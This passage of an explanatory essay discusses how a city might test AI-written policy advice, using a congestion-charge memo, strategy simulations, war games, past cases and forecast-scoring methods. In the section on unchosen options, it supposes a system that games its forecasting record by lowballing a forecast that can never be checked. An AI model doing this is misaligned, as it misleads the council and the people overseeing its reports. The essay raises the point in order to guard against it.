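Leaving the overall judgement to people means that a person has to give reasons others can question, and that an elected council keeps the choice between saving drivers money and having cleaner air. Nobody has shown that people judge advice of this kind more accurately than an AI judge does. An AI judge's overall score can still be useful as a reason to check the evaluator's. If pooled verdicts from several models rate a memo far below the evaluator's score, somebody should find out why before the vote.

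AI judges can do more of the screening when there are many memos. Suppose the city has 200 proposals and time to read 40. Several models could compare the proposals in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and people could read the 20 that rank highest. They should also read 20 chosen at random from the other 180. If a tenth of those 180 deserved a place near the top, the random sample would have an 89% chance of containing at least one of them.

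Before relying on these methods, the city should test them on memos with planted flaws. It should compare evaluators working alone, evaluators with AI help, and the AI's verdicts accepted without question, counting false alarms as well as flaws found. Many tests leave out the third condition, so they can't show whether evaluators with AI help do worse than the AI alone. In Study 1, evaluators improved from 55% to 71% with AI help, but the model alone scored 75%.

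## Testing advice against simulations, past cases and forecasts

Planted flaws show whether evaluators can find known errors, with or without AI help, but not whether the city should adopt the charge. Four other tests come closer to answering that question, though each has known correct answers only to a slightly different one.

| Test | Where the answer comes from | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
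| Simulation | The rules of an artificial world | Whether the real world follows those rules |
| Past case | What happened after a real decision | What the rejected options would have done |
| Forecast | What happens after the present decision | The rejected options, and effects that nobody will measure |
| Later or indirect scoring | A future evaluator's grade, or another group's forecasts | Whether that evaluator or group is right |

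### The Back Bay Battery simulation

Business schools use simulations in which students run an invented company for several years. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, tested 34 AI models on one of them, Back Bay Battery, in which the player manages a battery manufacturer for eight years. At the start, an established battery technology brings in about 80% of revenue and a newer technology, the supercapacitor, brings in the rest. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a small research budget between the two. In the main version, a player who badly misses the sales forecasts or loses money three years running is fired, which ends the run.

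A program gave each model the information a student would see, and the model replied with 14 numbers and an explanation. Nobody told the models whether to aim for profit, revenue or growth, because students also have to decide that themselves.

Players also don't know what the designers have programmed. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the old batteries, and good management can only limit the loss. Supercapacitors sell poorly until several years of research have improved them enough, and then sales can grow very fast. The best results usually come from protecting the old business while making modest, early investments in the new one.

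Allen and McDonald combined three results into one score: total profit, total revenue, and revenue from supercapacitors in the final year (which they left out of total revenue). They put each result on a scale from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best and took the average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{x_k - \text{worst}_k}{\text{best}_k - \text{worst}_k}$$

The baseline was the first attempts of 249 MBA students at a leading American business school, from five years between 2018 and 2025. Early models such as GPT-3.5 did much worse than the students. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest average score, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four came out in early 2025 and beat the students' average. More advanced models from later that year, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored below both the students and those four.

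The later models made good profits from the old batteries but invested too little in supercapacitors. GPT-5, for example, paused supercapacitor research because it would take too long and didn't suit what customers currently wanted. Some of the later models also got fired sooner. The later models were better than their predecessors at answering difficult science questions, so a city can't assume the system with the best general test scores is the best strategist. Models released since the last runs in December 2025 would need their own test.

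### Good strategy or the designers' theory

A high score shows that a player did well in a world built to teach a particular lesson. One of the simulation's designers, Clayton Christensen, was known for his theory of disruption, in which successful companies fail because they protect their existing business and neglect a new technology that looks unattractive at first. The designers built Back Bay Battery so that this theory holds. A manager who refused to invest in supercapacitors might do better if the technology never became good enough, but the simulation doesn't include that outcome. The students had an advantage because their course covered disruption and probably led them to expect it.

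The scoring also matters. Take two players with these results on the three scales:

| Player | Profit | Revenue | Final supercapacitor revenue | Equal weights | Profit counts 70%, the others 15% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects the old business | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Balances old and new | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The balanced player wins with equal weights but loses once profit counts for more than half. Equal weights also favour growth more than they seem to, because two of the three measures, total revenue and final supercapacitor revenue, reward it. These two had a correlation of 0.76 among the AI models. Scores also depend on the other runs, so a profit of $80 million scores 0.6 if the runs range from a loss of $100 million to a profit of $200 million, but 0.8 if the worst run lost $400 million. Allen and McDonald warn that the score is sensitive to its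 weights and that readers should look at the separate results too.

GPT-5 may have treated profit as its goal, so the researchers told the models to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing business profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly, so misunderstanding the goal probably explains little of their weakness. With the same instruction, o3-mini did much worse because it overspent on supercapacitors and was fired.

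In an easier version of the simulation, where players can't be fired, the later models again made good profits and neglected supercapacitors. The one large exception was GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which came first. The winner of the main version, o3-mini, did noticeably worse. According to an endnote, its high scores in the main version had often come from cautious pricing that kept it from being fired, not from investing boldly in supercapacitors. So even the top score in that version wasn't clear evidence of the balanced strategy that the simulation is meant to teach.

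A better test would use several worlds that look the same at the start but differ in whether the new technology later succeeds or stalls. A model that invested heavily in all of them would be following a habit, while a good strategist would respond to early signs of which world it was in. Allen and McDonald similarly recommend families of scenarios whose details vary.

Such tests help a city choose an AI system, but they don't test the memo. To test the memo, the city could enter the $6 charge into a computer model of its traffic. If the model assumes that each dollar keeps 2.5% of drivers away, it will reproduce the memo's 15% fall in traffic. If it assumes 1.5%, traffic falls by 9% and revenue is $54.6 million. The simulation could still help work out consequences, such as which side streets would fill up with drivers avoiding the charge, but the city needs evidence from real drivers to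 choose between 1.5% and 2.5%.

### Games and staged crises

Unlike Back Bay Battery, strategy games have real opponents. Ozzie Gooen, who develops software for analysing decisions, lists performance in Civilization V as one of the strong ways to test an AI system's strategic ability (Gooen, *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*). Players lead rival civilisations through up to 500 turns of building, diplomacy and war.

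John Chen of the University of Arizona has had language models play the game, and describes the results in ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*. The models could predict that a country they invaded might fight back, but they often overlooked that a third country might attack both sides during the war. They also changed failing plans only when they were already losing. The models differed in how they played. Claude tended to try to win through science, and in one game it neglected its army so badly that Chen, playing as its ally, had to protect it with his own units.

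An evaluator could look for the same faults in a memo. For example, the congestion memo might consider how drivers will react to the charge but not that a shopping centre outside the city might then offer them free parking. Still, unlike a city, a game has a fixed way to win, and the models may behave differently because they recognise that it is a game. Chen told the models in some games that they were governing a real civilisation, which had no effect, and in others that they should consider the ethics of nuclear weapons, which had some effect. No model reliably gave up nuclear weapons, but the models may not have treated the game as real even when told it was.

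Staged crises are closer to policy advice. For PresidentBench, ChinaTalk's host Jordan Schneider had models lead the United States through invented emergencies, such as a pandemic and a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan, with a new problem about every six months. In the Taiwan scenario, a Chinese model predicted an invasion but did little about it, while Claude tried to keep the island independent. This difference could reflect values as much as skill. Florian Brand, an AI engineer, suggests removing real country names to see whether the decisions change. Claude also wrote the scenarios, which might give it an advantage.

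*AI as Strategist* (Mazarr, 2026), a book chapter by a researcher at the think tank RAND, describes exercises in which Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini acted as national strategists and reacted to one another's moves. Even models that understood the danger of escalation could still escalate towards conflict. Mazarr calls this "admittedly anecdotal evidence" because he tried only a few scenarios. Such exercises can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. If a system avoids a mistake in all of 10 runs, it could still make that mistake up to about 26% of the time, at 95% confidence. After 100 runs without the mistake, that upper limit falls to about 3%.

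A city could simulate a crisis by telling the system that the charge is in its second week, a rail strike has begun and the mayor wants advice within the hour. The city should run the simulation many times with different details. Evaluators can then check whether the advice addresses the strike and accounts for what drivers, unions and the bus company will do next. But they still have to judge whether suspending the charge would be wise, because the city wrote the scenario without knowing the right response.

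### Past cases with the outcome hidden

A city could test the system on another city's past decision about a congestion charge. Staff would collect the documents that existed before the vote, remove names and dates, and ask the system for a recommendation and forecasts. They would then compare the forecasts with the later traffic counts. Evaluators who score the recommendation shouldn't see the counts, because knowing the outcome would bias their scores.

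A city that checks an AI system's advice against another city's experience should not give the system credit just for recommending what the other city did, or for rejecting a plan that failed there, because the other city may have been wrong or unlucky. The system's forecasts are easier to score. If it predicted that traffic would fall by 15% and traffic fell by 9%, the city can fairly judge that forecast, but it still can't tell from the result whether parking fees would have been better.

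Past cases are also a biased sample. Cities that introduced a charge probably had better buses and more willing voters than cities that rejected one. A system that forecasts well for cities that introduced a charge may be too optimistic about a city where the night-shift nurses have no bus.

As with well-known teaching cases, the system may also have access to the outcome through its training text or a web search, even if staff have removed the names.

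The solution to the Back Bay Battery simulation is described in public teaching materials, so Allen and McDonald disguised the simulation to keep models from recognizing it. They changed the company's name to EnergyCo, invented names for the technologies and customers, and rewrote the introduction. To test the disguise, they asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery and how to win EnergyCo. Four could explain how to win Back Bay Battery, but none gave useful advice about EnergyCo. Two responded that they didn't recognize it, and the other four made up a simulation.

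This shows that the new name alone didn't remind the models of the original. During the real runs, however, they also saw the market, the two technologies and eight years of figures, which might have. It would be more convincing to give a model the whole disguised introduction and ask which simulation it resembles, as an instructor can do with a disguised teaching case. Other checks are possible, but each has a weakness:

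| Check | Sign that the model knows the case | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Run the case with real names and with invented ones | It does much better with the real names | Real names also provide legitimate background knowledge |
| Compare cases from before and after its training data ends | Its accuracy drops | The later cases may be harder |
| Change a fact so that the best answer reverses | It still gives the historical answer | It may have overlooked the change |

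A system might make correct yes-or-no forecasts in 80 of 100 cases from before its training data ends and in 60 of 100 from afterwards. The drop is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 32. To check whether the later cases were harder, evaluators could give both sets to people who don't recognise any of them. If people's accuracy also drops by 20 points, the difference in difficulty explains the system's result. If their accuracy stays the same, the system's earlier success probably depended on memory.

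The safest cases are those whose outcomes don't exist yet.

### Three conditional forecasts

The city can test the memo itself by turning it into forecasts and waiting. "Traffic will fall by 15%" is too vague, because it doesn't say which traffic or when. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event on the assumption that the council chooses a particular option. The system might make three:

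| If the council... | Event in the first year | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| adopts the $6 charge | An average of 36,000 vehicles or fewer enter on each charging day | 70% |
| adopts the $6 charge | The city collects at least $50 million | 55% |
| raises parking fees by half instead | An average of 36,000 vehicles or fewer enter on each weekday | 40% |

The city also has to write down which sensors will count the vehicles and what happens to the forecasts if the charge starts late or the council exempts taxis.

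Evaluators can check whether the forecasts are consistent before anything happens. At $6 per vehicle on 250 days, raising $50 million requires about 33,300 paying vehicles a day. The charge can therefore meet both targets only if daily traffic is between roughly 33,300 and 36,000. The system's two probabilities add up to 125%, which implies at least a 25% chance that traffic falls in that range. That seems reasonable, because the memo forecasts 34,000.

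For a yes-or-no question, a simpler version of the Brier score uses only the probability of the event, $p$, and its outcome, $o$ (1 or 0), which halves the scores:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

If the council adopts the charge and traffic falls to 35,000, the 70% forecast scores $(0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.09$. If traffic stays at 38,000, it scores $0.7^2 = 0.49$.

The rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.25 by claiming 90%. But a single result can easily favour the worse forecaster. If traffic falls to 35,000, the person who claimed 90% scores 0.01 and beats the one who said 70%. If the true chance is always 70%, a city would need about 165 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that the 70% forecaster is better. With three scorable forecasts from each memo, it would need 55 memos.

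### Forecasts about the option nobody chose

The forecasts about whichever option the council doesn't choose will never resolve, whether that is the one about parking fees or the two about the charge. The city can therefore score only one side of the comparison between the options, which is the most important part of the advice.

A system rewarded for its forecasting record could exploit this by recommending the charge and giving parking fees only a 5% chance of reducing traffic enough. If the council follows the advice, nobody will find out that 5% was far too low. The city can reduce this risk by asking for the parking forecast separately, from someone who doesn't know what the memo recommends. It can also get results for both options where it can try them on a small scale, for example by raising parking fees in some randomly chosen districts and not others, but that's hard to do with a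 charge on the whole centre.

Even good conditional forecasts can mislead a council about cause and effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments were more likely to require masks when many people were dying, so a forecaster could expect more deaths with a mandate than without one while still believing that mandates save lives.

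The same could happen with the charge. Say that next year's economy is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the council is more likely to adopt the charge if the streets are full:

| Economy | Vehicles without the charge | Vehicles with the charge | Chance that the council adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 48,000 | 40,800 | 90% |
| Weak | 36,000 | 30,600 | 10% |

The charge cuts traffic by 15% in both cases. But someone who learns only that the council adopted it can infer that the economy is probably strong, so the best forecast is $0.9 \times 40{,}800 + 0.1 \times 30{,}600 = 39{,}780$ vehicles. If the council rejected it, the best forecast is $0.1 \times 48{,}000 + 0.9 \times 36{,}000 = 37{,}200$. A councillor who compared these two correct forecasts would wrongly conclude that the charge increases traffic.

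Karger and colleagues address this by asking what would happen if the policy came into force immediately and nothing else changed in the short run. Forecasters then don't have to consider why the council adopted it. For the congestion charge, forecasters would predict traffic with an immediate charge and again without one. The difference is their estimate of the charge's effect, but nobody can observe both outcomes.

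### A grade from a future evaluator

Gooen proposes that people agree now to have a strategy, written by a person or an AI system, graded in ten years by the most trusted AI evaluator of the time. Until then, forecasters predict the grade. The city could ask them what score out of 100 the congestion memo will get in 2036, and reward those who come closest. It would have their predictions before the vote. Gooen also suggests that the grading could wait until people consider some AI system good enough.

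People may trust an evaluator that isn't accurate. A future AI system could be trained on today's AI-written memos and miss the same things they do, or people could trust it because it argues well. Forecasters would then earn money by predicting its mistakes. Its training data could also include the results of the charge, so it might rate a sensible memo poorly because of bad luck.

In the proposal's defence, the evaluator only has to be better than the ones available now, and it will have ten more years of evidence about road charges. The city could also commit today to using several evaluators from different developers, testing them on memos with planted flaws, and asking for separate grades for the decision's quality and its results. These steps would reduce the problem of luck, but they wouldn't show what would have happened with higher parking fees, and the evaluators' values might still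 differ from those of today's residents.

Ten years is also a long time for forecasters to wait for a reward. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* discusses paying them sooner by having them predict what forecasters will think in five years. Those later forecasters would predict the next group's opinion, and so on until the outcome is known. The author isn't sure this would work better than a single long-running market, and each group could pass the same mistake on to the next until the end.

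### Predicting another group's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring lets an organiser score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks everyone to predict the other group's median forecast. Those who come closest earn the most. Forecasters who expect the other group to try to be accurate should therefore do the same.

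But the forecasters could also all agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they give the same number for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say 0 without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful research. None of them would gain by being the only one to change. But if everyone knows that one of the three will always do the research, the other two have to do it as well, provided they expect careful research to lead to the same answer. This is why the method needs forecasters with a reputation for accuracy.

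The researchers first tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions that would soon have answers, such as what COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather would be about four weeks later. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups and added 17 "superforecasters", who had been among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better.

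| Group | How people could win a bonus | Error of best estimates | Error across the whole range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | By chance | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Ordinary scoring | By being close to the real outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | By being close to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | By being close to the real outcome | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring produced best estimates about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring, but it did slightly worse when people also had to give a range for the answer. The questions were short-term ones on which superforecasters had good records, so the result may not hold for forecasts about a city centre in ten years' time.

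For the second study, run in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated American COVID-19 deaths with and without each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies' effects in 2020 similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to help most, saving more than 40,000 lives that year.

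Nobody can check that number, but the forecast for what would happen without a sudden change of policy can be checked against actual deaths. The combined median was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the actual figure was about 379,000. For 2021 the forecasters expected about 110,000, but there had been nearly 317,000 by the end of September. The teams' close agreement did not make their forecasts accurate. They could still have been right about which policies would help most, since an error in the total doesn't have to change the ranking. Later research agreed with parts of the ranking, such as the small benefit of banning only large gatherings, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders.

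Karger and colleagues discuss several ways the method could fail. Forecasters on opposite teams could secretly agree on their answers, so the organiser should keep the teams anonymous or use more than two. Forecasters could also withhold information that only they have. If only one forecaster has heard that the main bridge will close next year, mentioning it would move her forecast away from the other team's. The researchers recommend large teams that share information freely. If each member of the other team has a 10% chance of discovering the closure, a team of 50 will miss it only 0.5% of the time. But a team of five, which is more realistic for a city, will miss it 59% of the time.

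*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a later design that deals with this more directly. Forecasters report one after another, with some chance that the market closes after each report. Most of them are paid according to how close they came to the last forecast. The last forecaster has the most information, so an earlier one who reveals the bridge closure can expect later forecasts to take it into account.

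Both designs work poorly when everyone makes the same mistake. Astral Codex Ten points out that all the forecasters could find the same well-known paper and copy its results. Copies of one AI model share even more mistakes, so a city that uses AI forecasters should put models from different developers on each team, along with people who know the city.

### Combining the tests with evaluators' scores

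In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend scoring forecasts for accuracy where possible. Where nothing else is available, such as for long-term scenarios and the effects of policies, they recommend reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict other forecasters' judgements. A city can divide the memo in the same way, using Brier scores for dated forecasts, a reciprocal panel to compare the charge with parking fees, and evaluators to score the reasoning and look for omissions. Simulations and past cases mainly help the city decide which AI system to use and which of its faults to look for.

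The city should keep these results separate rather than average them into one number. A system's high score in Back Bay Battery doesn't make up for an error in this memo's revenue figure, and a memo with excellent forecasts can still omit parking fees. The city should also decide, before seeing the results, which ones could change the recommendation.

When two groups give different probabilities for the same event, averaging them is often reasonable, because the Brier score of the average forecast is never worse than the average of the separate scores. If the evaluators give the traffic target a 70% chance and a separate panel of forecasters gives it 30%, one group will score 0.09 and the other 0.49, for an average of 0.29. Their combined forecast of 50% will score 0.25 whether or not the target is met. But the groups should explain their reasons before averaging. If the forecasters chose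 30% because they know that the railway will close for repairs, the evaluators should revise their own forecast instead of averaging the two.

Other conflicts need different responses:

| Conflict | What to do |
|---|---|
| Evaluators like the memo, but forecasters expect a much smaller effect | Recalculate the memo with the forecasters' figure and see whether the recommendation survives |
| Evaluators like the memo, but the system did badly in simulations | Look for the same weakness in the memo, such as neglect of long-term investment |
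| The system's past forecasts were accurate, but evaluators find the memo's reasoning poor | Trust similar forecasts more, and still have the omissions corrected |
| The reciprocal panel prefers parking fees, but evaluators prefer the charge | Find the estimate that separates them, and check whether the panel relied on a single study |

For example, forecasters may expect traffic to fall by 6% instead of 15%. Expected revenue would then be $56.4 million instead of $51 million, because more drivers would pay. The charge would look better to a council that mainly wants money for buses and worse to one that mainly wants emptier streets. The evaluators should tell the council that the recommendation depends on which aim the council puts first.

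If the groups still disagree after comparing their reasons, the council can choose a reversible option. It could introduce the charge for one year and announce that it will reconsider if more than 36,000 vehicles a day still enter the centre. This would show whether the forecasts about the charge were right, but it wouldn't test the one about parking fees. The council would have to agree on the number before the trial begins, because afterwards each side will have a reason to prefer a different one.
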